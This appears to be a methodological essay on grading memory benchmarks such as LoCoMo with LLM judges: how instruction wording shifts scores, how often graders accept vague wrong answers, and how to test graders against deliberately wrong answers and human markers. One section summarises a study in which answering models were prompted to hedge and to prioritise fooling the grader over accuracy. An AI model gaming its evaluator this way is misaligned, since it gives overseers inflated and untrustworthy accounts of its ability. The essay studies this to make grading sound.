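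The paper does not report how its grader, GPT-4.1-mini, marked this answer, so the example shows what the authors consider correct, not that the grader accepted a wrong answer. The grader does not seem to have been lenient about everything. The authors mention that some of the answers it marked wrong gave a month where the reference had an exact date. They also argue that all LoCoMo papers should use one fixed instruction, grader and scoring rule, which would at least make the scores comparable.

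### What a different instruction does to the scores

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, used GPT-4o-mini to grade six memory systems on LoCoMo with three different instructions, taken from earlier papers on three of the systems. MAGMA's instruction uses a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Nemori's is generous and accepts an answer with the same "meaning or topic" as the reference. SimpleMem's requires the core fact but allows small date differences and partial answers that are still sufficient.

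| System | MAGMA's instruction | Nemori's instruction | SimpleMem's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| A-Mem | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| MemSkill | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

The grading instruction can change which system comes first, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know. MAGMA leads Nemori by 6.8 points under its own instruction, trails by 4.0 under Nemori's and leads by 1.6 under SimpleMem's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the order of the systems is robust, which is true of the bottom four, since they keep their places under all three instructions. Three of the paper's authors also built MAGMA. An instruction does not always favour the system it came with, since SimpleMem does slightly worse under its own than under the other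 two.

Compared with MAGMA's instruction, the generous instruction raised Nemori's score by 17.9 points and MAGMA's by 7.1, but barely changed the scores of SimpleMem and MemSkill. Nemori may have given more answers that were on topic but incomplete, which would earn part of a mark under MAGMA's instruction and a full mark under the generous one. Or MAGMA's scale may have taken marks from Nemori's correct answers. We can't tell which explanation is right without human marks for the same answers.

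These shifts are large for LoCoMo. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple retrieval method with 12 memory systems. The simple method came first on LoCoMo, by 0.95 points with one answering model and 0.65 with another. According to Mem0's documentation, *memory evaluation*, inconsistent grading alone makes scores uncertain by about one point either way.

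Hebb Mind, a competitor of Mem0, reports a smaller effect on its *LoCoMo* page. It graded one set of answers to 1,540 questions twice with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The answers scored 73.8% with Hebb Mind's own instruction, which allows at most one missing item in a list, and 77.9% with a newer instruction from Mem0, a difference of about 63 answers. Hebb Mind says the Mem0 instruction accepts a list if one item is right and a date if it is within 14 days of the correct one. These rules are clearer than "same topic", but they still allow missing or wrong content.

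Telling the grader to be strict does not reliably correct lenient grading. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and compared the marks with the average of two human graders. The exam was worth 35 points, and the two humans differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers then replaced a neutral opening line, which asked for a "strict but fair" teaching assistant, with three harsher sentences. The first called the grader a "HARSH teaching assistant", the second asked for the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and the third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

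With the harsher opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models had average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The strongest closed models were affected less, with GPT-5.5's average error rising from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75.

The harsh tone was not the main cause. Mistral Small 24B still had an average error of 25 points when "FAIR" replaced "HARSH" and the other two sentences stayed the same. In a separate test of three models, the ban on partial credit was enough by itself to make two of them stop giving marks. The ban conflicted with the prompt's marking scheme, which included partial credit. In two runs checked by hand, the written explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions that received a zero. But the conflict does not explain every failure, because removing the detailed marking breakdown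 made the results worse.

On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students, the same three sentences made ten of the models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had been marking this exam too generously, so the added severity offset some of their error. Marking long pieces of code is a different task from answer matching, so these numbers may not hold for LoCoMo. But the study is still good reason to describe what a correct answer must contain instead of asking the grader to be generous or strict. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* similarly recommends detailed scoring guidelines with examples of passes and fails. *MemGPT*'s grading instruction had these, but Mem0's version left them out.

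### Partial credit depends on the wording

The mark for an incomplete answer depends on a sentence or two in the instruction. MAGMA's instruction gives 0.4 to an answer that "touches on topic but misses significant info", while Mem0's gives a full mark for touching on the topic. *DeferMem* also includes LongMemEval's rule, which marks an answer wrong if it has only some of the required information. A grading function in the software library PyTorch Geometric (*Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*) gives 4 to a fully equivalent answer and 2 to one that is partly contained in the reference and almost equivalent to it.

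Take a hypothetical system that gives 60 complete answers, 30 vague on-topic answers and 10 that are entirely wrong. If the grader follows each instruction literally, the scores are:

| Instruction | Mark for a vague on-topic answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's | 1 | 90% |
| MAGMA's | 0.4 | 72% |
| LongMemEval's | 0 | 60% |

*DeferMem* grades LoCoMo answers with Mem0's rule and most LongMemEval answers with LongMemEval's own rule, so the same incomplete answer could pass on one benchmark and fail on the other. A higher score on LoCoMo than on LongMemEval would not by itself show that the system remembers LoCoMo's conversations better.

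Incomplete answers should sometimes pass. For LongMemEval's questions about personal preferences, the instruction in *Memory Tax* (2026) is to accept a response that uses the person's information correctly, even if it does not cover every point in the marking criteria. This is sensible when somebody asks for a restaurant recommendation, because a good reply need not mention everything they like to eat, but it would be a bad rule for a question about which two cities somebody lived in. The benchmark's authors have to decide whether incomplete answers can pass for each type of question and write it down.

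### A replacement instruction

The draft below gives the grader the question, the date on which somebody asked it, the reference answer, the candidate answer and a list of required facts. The benchmark's authors write this list along with the reference answer. The instruction opens with "Check the candidate answer against the required facts. Do not answer the question yourself." The remaining lines are:

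| Matter | Line of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Required facts | For each required fact, copy the words of the candidate answer that state it. If there are none, write MISSING. |
| Underspecified answers | A vaguer term does not state a fact: "a souvenir" does not state "a shell necklace". A more precise term does, if it agrees with the fact. |
| Several answers | If the candidate answer offers alternatives without choosing one, write MISSING for that fact, even if one alternative is right. |
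| Contradictions | Write CONTRADICTION if any part of the answer conflicts with a required fact, or adds an item to a list labelled complete. Ignore other extra details. |
| Dates and numbers | Accept the same value in any format. Work out relative dates from the date of the question. A nearby date or a longer period does not state the fact unless the fact allows it. |
| Refusals | If the candidate answer only declines to answer, write NOT ATTEMPTED, unless the required fact is that the question has no answer. |
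| Partial credit | Do not give a mark. A program will count the facts. |

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of memory for personal assistants, is a precedent for listing facts separately. Its graders check small criteria one by one, including whether an answer leaves out information that is no longer valid. Having the grader copy the candidate's words for each fact should make it harder to pass a vague answer, because the answer will have no words that state the fact. In the accident example, the grader would have to find words in the answer that express "hurt" and "break from pottery".

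The line on several answers resembles a rule in *Memory Tax* for multiple-choice questions, where a response passes only if it "commits to exactly one option". Unlike alternatives, the items in a list can all be right. If somebody bought a necklace, a mug and a surfboard, an answer with all three is correct, so the draft rejects extra items only when the authors have labelled the reference list complete. When the list is incomplete, a system could pass by naming every plausible souvenir, which the authors can prevent by asking for one particular purchase.

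Any tolerance for dates belongs in the required fact, where it can suit the question. One LongMemEval question, shown on a results page for the memory system Hindsight, asks how many days ago somebody attended a networking event. The reference answer is 26 days, with a note that 27 is also acceptable if the last day is counted. The note allows both ways of counting without accepting dates that are a day off elsewhere in the benchmark.

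An instruction to mark refusals as wrong needs an exception, because some memory benchmarks include questions about things that never happened, and declining to answer those is correct. LoCoMo has more than 400 such questions, which Mem0's evaluation left out.

Because of the last line, the grader does not decide whether to give partial credit. If the benchmark gives no credit for incomplete answers, the program awards 1 when the answer states every required fact and contradicts none, and 0 otherwise. If the benchmark does give partial credit, the program can award the share of required facts that the answer states. The grader's task is the same under both rules, so anyone can recalculate the score under the other rule without running the grader again.

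To try the draft by hand, suppose the question is "What did I buy in Hawaii, and on what date?" and the required facts are "a shell necklace" and "7 May 2023". The last column gives a literal reading of Mem0's instruction, not a grader's output.

| Candidate answer | Necklace | Date | Result under the draft | Mem0's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You bought that pretty necklace made of shells, on May 7th, 2023. | Stated | Stated | Correct | Correct |
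| You brought home a souvenir from your spring trip. | Missing | Missing | Incorrect | Correct |
| A shell necklace, in May 2023. | Stated | Missing | Incorrect, or half a mark | Correct |
| Either a shell necklace or a coral bracelet, on 7 May 2023. | Missing | Stated | Incorrect, or half a mark | Correct |
| I have no record of that trip. | Missing | Missing | Not attempted | Wrong |

*MemGPT* counts "That cute necklace" as correct, but a grader following the draft would reject it because it leaves out the shells. If "necklace" is considered enough, it should be the required fact. The human marking rules should specify how to mark such underspecified answers, and the grader's instruction should follow the same rules.

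This instruction has not been tested. A small model may fail to follow all seven rules, or may copy words that do not state the fact. The instruction may also be too strict, because a list of required facts can have gaps like those in the reference lists that Feng and colleagues tested.

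## Testing the grader with deliberately wrong answers

Anyone who plans to use the draft instruction above, or one copied from an earlier paper, should test it first. The most direct test is to write wrong answers, give them to the grader and count how many it accepts. A system's real answers may be less useful for this, because most may be right and few of the wrong ones may be vague. When all the answers are wrong, every acceptance is an error, so the share accepted is the false acceptance rate for the type of answer tested.

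### The LoCoMo audit

In a 2026 audit of LoCoMo, penfieldlabs generated wrong answers to 1,540 questions, which is all of LoCoMo except the questions about things that never happened. GPT-4o-mini graded them with the settings and the generous instruction that published evaluations use. It accepted 10.61% of the answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, and 62.81% of the vague answers, which identified the right topic but left out every detail. The auditors point out that a memory system with weak retrieval produces the same kind of vague answer, because it finds the right conversation but extracts nothing specific from it.

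With 1,540 questions, chance adds only about 2.4 points of uncertainty either way to the higher figure. How the auditors wrote the answers matters more. Their post links to a public repository with the methodology and scripts, but doesn't describe how they wrote the answers or say whether people checked that each one was wrong. It can be hard to judge whether a vague answer is wrong. If the reference is "a shell necklace", many people would pass "a necklace" and few would pass "a souvenir", so a test made up of answers like "a necklace" would make any grader look lenient.

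The auditors also checked the reference answers against the conversations and found 99 faulty answers (6.4%). One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only mentions "this beauty" and the picture's caption is "a red sports car". The model name appears only in the search string used to find the stock photo, and no memory system sees that string. In another case, someone speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", but the reference answer gives the Sunday's date. Another 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

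These faults can't explain the high acceptance rate. A faulty reference could make a supposedly wrong answer right, but even if the grader accepted all 99 affected answers, it still accepted about 60% of the other 1,441. The count of faulty references has some independent support. For *LazyMem*, a paper on another memory system, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three people check the 314 questions from LoCoMo's last two conversations, and they found 19 faulty references (6.1%).

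Penfield Labs, which ran the audit, has a commercial interest in the result. Its product gives AI assistants long-term memory (*Penfield Documentation*) and has a paid plan (G2, *Penfield Memory*), so the company competes with the systems whose LoCoMo scores it questions. This is a reason to rerun the scripts before relying on the exact percentages, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a stronger grader on the same wrong answers. The closest substitute is a comparison in *User as Code* (2026), a paper on a memory system for personal assistants. It ran two graders with the same generous instruction on seven systems' real answers to 600 LoCoMo questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every system 2 to 6 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash did, and the order of the systems stayed the same.

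The published figures also allow an estimate of how lenient Gemini was. For the paper's own system, Gemini accepted 78.8% of the answers and Claude 75.7%, and they disagreed on 8.2%. This means that only Gemini accepted about 5.65% of the answers and only Claude accepted about 2.55%. Claude rejected 24.3%, and Gemini accepted about 23% of those. The same calculation for another system, MemMachine, gives 20%. If all of Claude's verdicts were right, these would be Gemini's false acceptance rates on real answers, roughly a third of the rate the audit found for vague ones. But Claude was given the same instruction and may have accepted vague answers too.

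### Scores above the ceiling

Readers can use the list of faulty references to check published scores without regrading any answers. If the grader follows the references exactly, a system that answers every question correctly will lose the 99 questions with faulty references and score 1,441 out of 1,540, or 93.6%. A higher score means the grader marked some answers to those 99 questions as correct.

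ContextStream, which sells a memory product, reports 1,474 correct answers, or 95.7%. That is 33 more than the audit's ceiling of 93.6%, which the company's own page cites, so the grader must have given credit on at least 33 of the 99 faulty questions. ContextStream scored 95.8% on the 770 questions it kept out of tuning, so tuning to the test questions does not seem to be the cause.

Some of those marks may have been deserved. If the system answered "a red sports car" and the reference was "Ferrari 488 GTB", a lenient grader would pass an answer that is true to the conversation. The system could also have made the same mistake as the reference, for example by working out the wrong date for "last Saturday". The excess shows that the ceiling is not a hard limit and suggests either a lenient grader or shared mistakes, but it does not show that the score is too high.

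Some published scores for single question categories also exceed what a perfect system could earn, but the excess can be very few questions. LoCoMo's four scored categories have 282, 321, 96 and 841 questions, according to the results page of the memory system AutoMem. One percentage point is about one question in the smallest category and eight in the largest, so a couple of disputed reference answers could account for a one-point excess in the smallest category.

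The check works only near the top of the scale, because a lenient grader can add 20 points to a mediocre system's score and still leave it well below 93.6%.

### How much a system gains from vague errors

Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time and the grader accepts every right answer. The first system's errors are all specific, so by the audit's rates it scores 60 + 0.1061 × 40 = 64.2%. The second system's errors are all vague, so it scores 60 + 0.6281 × 40 = 85.1%. The second system would appear to lead by almost 21 points, even though the two are equally accurate.

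In the extreme case, a system that was right only 4% of the time and vague otherwise would match the first system's score of 64.2%. Real systems make a mixture of errors, and the table shows how the mixture affects the score of a system that is right 60% of the time.

| Share of the wrong answers that are vague | False acceptance rate | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 64.2% |
| 25% | 23.7% | 69.5% |
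| 50% | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| 75% | 49.8% | 79.9% |
| 100% | 62.8% | 85.1% |

For systems at this level, raising the vague share by 5 points adds about one point to the score. The simple retrieval method that Bao and colleagues tested led 12 memory systems on LoCoMo by less than that.

penfieldlabs drew a much stronger conclusion, that when a grader accepts 63% of wrong answers, "score differences below that threshold are not interpretable". This doesn't follow. The 63% is a share of the wrong answers, not of all answers, so a system that is right 60% of the time can gain at most 25 points from it. It is also the rate for a set of answers that the auditors made vague on purpose. The rate for a real system depends on which wrong answers that system gives.

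If two systems make the same mixture of errors, the better one still scores higher even at the worst rate, although a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 3.7. That smaller lead still shows which system is better if there are enough questions to rule out chance.

If the mixtures differ, the audit's two false acceptance rates still put bounds on each system's true accuracy. Solving the score formula for true accuracy gives (score − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate). A system that scores 95% is right at least 87% of the time, even if all its errors are vague, while one that scores 60% is right at most 55% of the time, even if all its errors are specific. The first is therefore clearly better, whatever mixture of errors each one makes.

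The next table gives the score gap at which the higher-scoring system must be more accurate, again assuming that the grader accepts every right answer and that its false acceptance rate for each system lies between the audit's two figures. These gaps don't account for sampling error.

| Higher score | The other system is certainly less accurate if it scores below | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | 7 points |
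| 90% | 76.0% | 14 points |
| 80% | 51.9% | 28 points |
| 70% | 27.9% | 42 points |

The gap is about 1.4 times the distance between the higher score and 100%. These are worst cases, since they require one system to make only vague errors and the other to make no vague errors. The auditors are right to distrust leads of a point or two on LoCoMo, but large leads are still evidence that one system is more accurate.

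### Vague answers and a strict instruction

Some researchers have deliberately tried to fool graders with vague answers and mostly failed. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, took 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question in four ways:

- The plain version was three or four sentences long and kept to the point.
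- The verbose version was 10 to 15 sentences long.
- For the strategic version, the prompt told the model to stay vague, to include several answers if it was unsure and to put fooling the grader ahead of accuracy.
- For the contradictory version, the model saw the options. It put the best one near the start and the worst near the end, and presented them as equally correct. The prompt's example names both Madrid and Barcelona as the capital of Spain.

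Four graders judged whether the content of each answer matched the reference, following an instruction that began "You are a strict grader". They scored each answer 1 or 0 in one set of runs, and between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 in another.

The plain answers usually earned the highest average score. The researchers also measured how often an attack succeeded, meaning that the manipulated answer got a higher mark than the plain answer to the same question. The table gives the range of success rates for the strategic answers on GPQA-Diamond.

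| Grader | Marks of 1 or 0 | Marks from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1% to 3.8% | 32.6% to 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% to 6.5% | 20.7% to 34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% to 9.4% | 17.4% to 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% to 7.6% | 13.0% to 28.3% |

Khatore and colleagues conclude that yes/no marks are harder to game than graded scores. This is probably right, but the measure exaggerates the difference because it counts even a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 on the graded scale as a success, while a yes/no mark has to change from no to yes.

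The researchers also name only one exception to the averages, Gemma on GPQA-Diamond, which scored manipulated answers above plain ones. Their detailed results for the strategic answers show slight gains with Qwen3-4B as the grader too. With graded marks, strategic answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two answering models, scored slightly higher than its plain answers in seven of eight comparisons.

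Gemma sometimes passed every answer in a set. A manipulated answer can't do better than a plain answer that has already passed, so Gemma's low attack success rates don't show that it resisted the attacks. Testing it on a few dozen wrong answers would have revealed its leniency.

Unlike the audit, the experiment compares a model that tries to be vague with one that tries to be right, and the vague one usually scores lower. This may be partly because its answers were worse, since the prompt told the model it need not be accurate. Nobody marked which answers were wrong, so the results do not give a false acceptance rate. The success rates are also shares of all questions, including those where the plain answer had already passed. If the plain answers failed on half of the questions, a success rate of 9.4% would mean that almost 19% of the failures turned into passes.

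The two results are therefore compatible. A grader can accept many vague wrong answers, yet a system that could have answered correctly would still score lower by being vague. The practical concern for benchmark makers is a system that gives vague answers because it doesn't know the correct ones.

### An audit that found a strict grader

Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that LoCoMo grading is not always lenient. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade 12 methods' answers to 314 LoCoMo questions and 13 methods' answers to 100 LongMemEval questions. Three people checked every verdict and decided by majority. The error rates below are based on the numbers of right and wrong answers implied by the published scores, which are rounded for LoCoMo.

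| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts checked | 3,768 | 1,300 |
| False rejections | 293 | 18 |
| False acceptances | 1 | 16 |
| False rejection rate | about 12% | 1.8% |
| False acceptance rate | about 0.1% | 5.0% |

On LoCoMo, this grader rarely accepted wrong answers, which was the error the audit found, but it rejected many correct ones. Correcting these errors raised the methods' scores by 4 to 11 points and changed some of their rankings. A memory system called NanoMemory had scored 68%, just ahead of two plain retrieval methods at 67% and 66%. After the corrections, NanoMemory scored 72% and both retrieval methods scored 74%.

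The wording of the instruction may explain part of the difference from the audit. Yu and colleagues say they used the official LoCoMo grading prompt and changed only the model. But Gadzhiev and Kislov note that the original LoCoMo paper scored answers by word overlap, so it is unclear which prompt Yu and colleagues used. The errors suggest that the prompt was not the generous one, or that the grader did not follow it. The grader rejected "3" where the other answer was "3 weddings", as well as relative dates such as "last week" that pointed to the right day, which the generous instruction accepts.

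The grading model was different too, but it is unlikely to be the cause on its own, because DeepSeek models are not strict in general. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compared four graders on the same LoCoMo answers and found an earlier DeepSeek model the most lenient and Claude Haiku 4.5 the strictest. Yu and colleagues' own grader leaned slightly towards leniency on LongMemEval, where it had a different instruction.

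The wrong answers were probably also of a different kind. The answering model's prompt instructed it to say what was missing when its memory was insufficient, instead of inventing facts. This should produce more refusals and fewer vague statements, but it can't fully explain the grader's low error rate. About 1,285 of the LoCoMo answers were wrong. If half of them were refusals that any grader would reject, and the other half were specific errors, a grader with the audit's 10.61% rate would still have accepted about 68 wrong answers, whereas this grader accepted one.

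The people who checked the grader's verdicts may have contributed to the result. They could see each verdict while they decided, which tends to make people agree with it, though they still overturned 293 rejections. They may also have been more lenient than the grader. If they passed underspecified answers, the grader's acceptances of those answers would be counted as correct and its rejections as errors. That would produce many false rejections and very few false acceptances, the pattern Yu and colleagues found.

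*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same pattern on a benchmark of legal questions. Two people marked GPT-4o's answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The grader accepted about 3% of the answers they considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but underspecified. The grader applied a stricter rule to these than the people did, and which of them was mistaken depends on the benchmark's marking rules.

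The studies don't support a general figure for how lenient graders are. The audit's rate applies only to GPT-4o-mini with the generous instruction and one set of vague answers. Anyone who changes one of these has to measure the rate again.

### Types of wrong answer

A wrong-answer test should cover several types of error and report the results for each type separately, because an average would hide a weakness like the one in the audit. The examples below use an invented question, "Where and when did Omar run his first marathon?", with the reference answer "Lisbon, in October 2022".

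| Type | Example | What it means if the grader accepts many |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | In Porto, in October 2022. | It gives a full mark when only part of the answer matches |
| Wrong date | In Lisbon, in October 2021. | It is too tolerant about dates |
| Vague | At a big race abroad, not long after he took up running. | It rewards being on topic |
| Several answers | In Lisbon or perhaps Porto, in October 2022. | A system can pass by hedging |
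| Another question's reference | A golden retriever called Max. | It is not comparing the answers |
| Restated question | This is about where and when Omar ran his first marathon. | It treats repeated words as content |
| Empty | (no text) | The parser or the grader has a fault |

The last three types are easy to reject, and they mainly catch broken pipelines. *GPBam*, the benchmark of German law exams, used two of them. For each of its 81 cases, the graders marked the true reference solution, the solution to another case and a copy of the case facts. The reference solution scored 100 every time, and the other two scored 0. The researchers call these controls the easy case, since a grader that has the reference solution can tell without legal judgement that an essay is about something else. Still, some graders make mistakes even on answers with no content. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*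 (2026), a grader occasionally gave credit for the single word "solution".

Vague answers need the most care and the most examples. They can leave out the place, the date or both, and can be slightly or extremely unspecific. It helps to write two vague answers for each question, one that omits a single required fact and one that omits all of them, because a grader may grade them very differently.

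The best wrong answers for testing a grader come from real systems, because they have the length, tone and hedging of the answers it will grade. Answers written for the test often don't. If there are too few real wrong answers, a model other than the grader can write more, using the real ones as examples. The new answers should be about as long as real ones, or the grader may reject them for their style rather than their errors.

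### Checking that the answers are wrong

Two people should read each answer with the question, the reference answer and the source material, but without the grader's verdict. They keep the answer in the test only if both consider it wrong under the benchmark's written marking rules. If an answer is vague, they can ask whether someone reading it could write down the reference answer.

Deliberately wrong answers should be checked against the source material because references can be faulty or incomplete. In the LoCoMo question about "last Saturday", the reference wrongly gives a Sunday, so a test writer who changed it to a Saturday would produce the right answer by accident. About one in 16 LoCoMo questions has a faulty reference and should be left out of the test. Missing answers, like those in the reference lists that Feng and colleagues checked, are harder to notice.

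The test also needs correct answers, since a grader that rejects everything would pass a test of only wrong ones. A simple method is to include one reworded correct answer for every wrong one and shuffle them. The correct answers should include the forms that Yu and colleagues' grader rejected, such as a bare number, a relative date and a correct answer followed by a cautious remark.

### Sample size and pass mark

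Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, included answers known to be right (positive controls) and answers known to be wrong (negative controls) in every grading run on LongMemEval, typically 12 of each. Chanhnourack decided beforehand that the grader had to judge at least 11 out of 12 correctly in each group. In the latest experiment, it judged all 288 controls correctly.

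Control groups this small catch a grader that has stopped working, but they can miss one that is moderately lenient. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers would pass a group of 12 about two times in three, and one that accepts 30% would still pass about one time in 12. The table shows how much a larger group helps. The middle column gives the highest false acceptance rate plausible at 95% confidence when the grader accepts none of the wrong answers. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that also works for small counts.

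| Wrong answers of one type | Upper limit if the grader accepts none | Interval if it accepts some |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1.5% to 35% (1 accepted) |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.7% to 20% (6 accepted) |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.5% to 17% (10 accepted) |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% to 14% (30 accepted) |

Chanhnourack gives an example of how a small control can mislead. A new setting for the answering model seemed safe because none of 60 previously correct answers became wrong. In the full run, about 3.4% of previously correct answers did. At that rate, the chance of seeing no change in 60 answers is about 13% (0.966^60).

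For most benchmarks, a reasonable start is 100 answers of each specific type, 300 vague answers, and about 20 of each easy type. The questions should come from as many sources as possible. LoCoMo has only ten conversations, and questions about the same conversation may cause the same errors, so the intervals above are somewhat too narrow for it. Chanhnourack dealt with this in a separate LoCoMo analysis by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions.

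The pass mark should depend on how much error in the benchmark scores is acceptable. False acceptances add (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate to a score. If the weakest system of interest is right 60% of the time and its score may be at most 2 points too high, the false acceptance rate must be at most 5%. The upper end of the confidence interval has to meet this limit, not just the measured rate, so the grader can accept at most 7 of 300 wrong answers.

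The people who run the test should write down the answer types, the number of answers, the pass mark and a limit for false rejections before they see any verdicts. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a failed type was unimportant, or that a narrow miss is close enough.

The grader's overall false acceptance rate for a system depends on how often that system makes each type of error. To estimate it, people can sort about 100 of the system's wrong answers into the types above, multiply each type's share by its false acceptance rate, and add the results. Suppose two systems are both right 60% of the time, but 10% of one system's errors and 30% of the other's are vague, and the rest are specific. At the audit's rates, the grader would accept 16% and 26% of their wrong answers, so they would score 66.3% and 70.5%. Doing this calculation before publishing a ranking shows whether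 one system's lead could come from the grader accepting its vague errors.

If the grader fails, the easiest fix is usually to change its instruction. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), for instance, instructs its LoCoMo grader to reject an answer that is "too vague to be considered equivalent" to the reference. Grading the same wrong answers under this instruction and the generous one would show how much the wording matters for a given grader. Each revision can fit the instruction a little too closely to the test answers, so it is best to set aside half of the questions at the start and use them only to test the final version.

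A new grading model needs a new test, even if the instruction stays the same. Including a small set of controls like Chanhnourack's in every run can catch sudden faults between full tests.

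## Checking the grader against human graders

A wrong-answer test shows only how a grader treats errors that somebody wrote or picked for the test. To find out how often the grader is right about the ordinary mix of answers that real systems give, people have to mark a sample of those answers themselves.

### Marking a sample

1. Draw answers from every system that the benchmark will rank and from every type of question.
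2. Remove the system names, the grader's verdicts and its explanations, then shuffle the answers.
3. Write the marking rules. Try them on about 30 answers that will not count, and rewrite any rule that the markers understood differently.
4. Have two people mark every answer without consulting each other.
5. Calculate how often the two agree before they see each other's marks.
6. Let them discuss the answers on which they differ, or ask a third person to decide, still without the grader's verdicts.
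7. Compare the settled marks with the verdicts, using a separate two-by-two table for each system and type of question.

The grading rules need to settle the cases that people argue about. *Judging the Judges* rejects underspecified answers, but it accepts correct answers however wordy they are and allows extra information unless it is false or conflicts with the rest of the answer. Human graders who didn't know enough to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and the researchers reviewed those answers again. Unless the model grader's instructions contain the same rules, comparing it with human graders partly measures the difference between two sets of rules.

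The human graders also need the source material. If they grade only against the reference answer, as in the study by Chandak and colleagues, their grades can't reveal errors in the reference.

Hiding the verdicts avoids the bias that may have affected the LoCoMo check by Yu and colleagues. Knowing whether a person or a model wrote an answer can also influence graders. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, had three reviewers grade each solution without this information. The task writers also graded solutions to their own tasks, but the researchers excluded those grades when measuring agreement because the writers knew the intended solution.

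Agreement between the two people comes first because it shows whether the rules work and gives a baseline for the grader's result. If two careful people agree on 92% of answers, a grader that agrees with each of them on 92% is doing about as well as a third person would. If they agree on only 75%, the rules or the questions need work before anyone judges the grader.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, illustrates most of these steps. Three people independently marked 1,000 responses, 200 from each of five prompt styles, using the same rules as the graders. Each pair of people agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of the responses. The researchers then compared each grader with the human consensus. Agreement was lowest for the "covert" prompts, both among the people and between people and graders, which a single overall figure would have hidden.

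People can grade short answers fairly quickly. *Judging the Judges* reports that human grading for its main comparison took about 10 hours for 400 answers from each of nine systems, or about ten seconds per answer. Legal or scientific answers take far longer.

### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

Percent agreement is the share of answers that the grader and the people mark the same way. When most answers are right, a grader can reach a high figure by accepting almost everything. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi correct for this by removing the agreement that two markers would reach by chance, if each marked answers correct at their usual rate without reading them:

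kappa or pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. The share of answers that people mark correct is h, and the share that the grader marks correct is g.

- For kappa, chance agreement = h × g + (1 − h) × (1 − g)
- For pi, chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of h and g

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa accepts that the two graders may mark answers correct at different rates, so it penalizes a grader less for accepting more answers than people do. Pi assumes a common rate and treats any difference as disagreement, so it is never higher than kappa. *Judging the Judges* switched from kappa to pi for this reason, although one of its appendices labels kappa's formula as pi. The choice makes little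 difference when the two rates are close.

Suppose people mark 900 of 1,000 answers right and 100 wrong. A lenient grader accepts all 900 right answers and 70 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the people on 930 answers, or 93%. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.876, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.44. The grader rejects only 30 of the 100 wrong answers, so its specificity is 30%.

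The table compares this invented grader with the real one in *Beyond Case Law*, the benchmark of legal questions whose grader was stricter than its human markers. In the right-hand column, the first four figures and the percent agreement come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Lenient grader (invented) | Strict grader (*Beyond Case Law*) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, share of all answers | 90.0% | 61.2% |
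| Wrong answers accepted | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| Percent agreement | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Scott's pi | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 30.0% | 96.8% |
| Score by human marks | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Score by the grader | 97.0% | 62.1% |

The lenient grader has the higher percent agreement, although it accepts most of the wrong answers. The stricter grader has the higher kappa and pi, which is a more sensible ranking. But you can't tell from any of these three figures that the lenient grader inflates scores and the stricter one deflates them.

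The human marks in *Beyond Case Law* are fairly reliable, since its two markers agreed at a kappa of 0.88. GPT-4o, the grader, was strict, even though it was marking its own answers, which might have made it lenient. Most of its false rejections were of answers that gave more specific detail than a short official answer. Its few false acceptances were mainly of generic answers that left out a required name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

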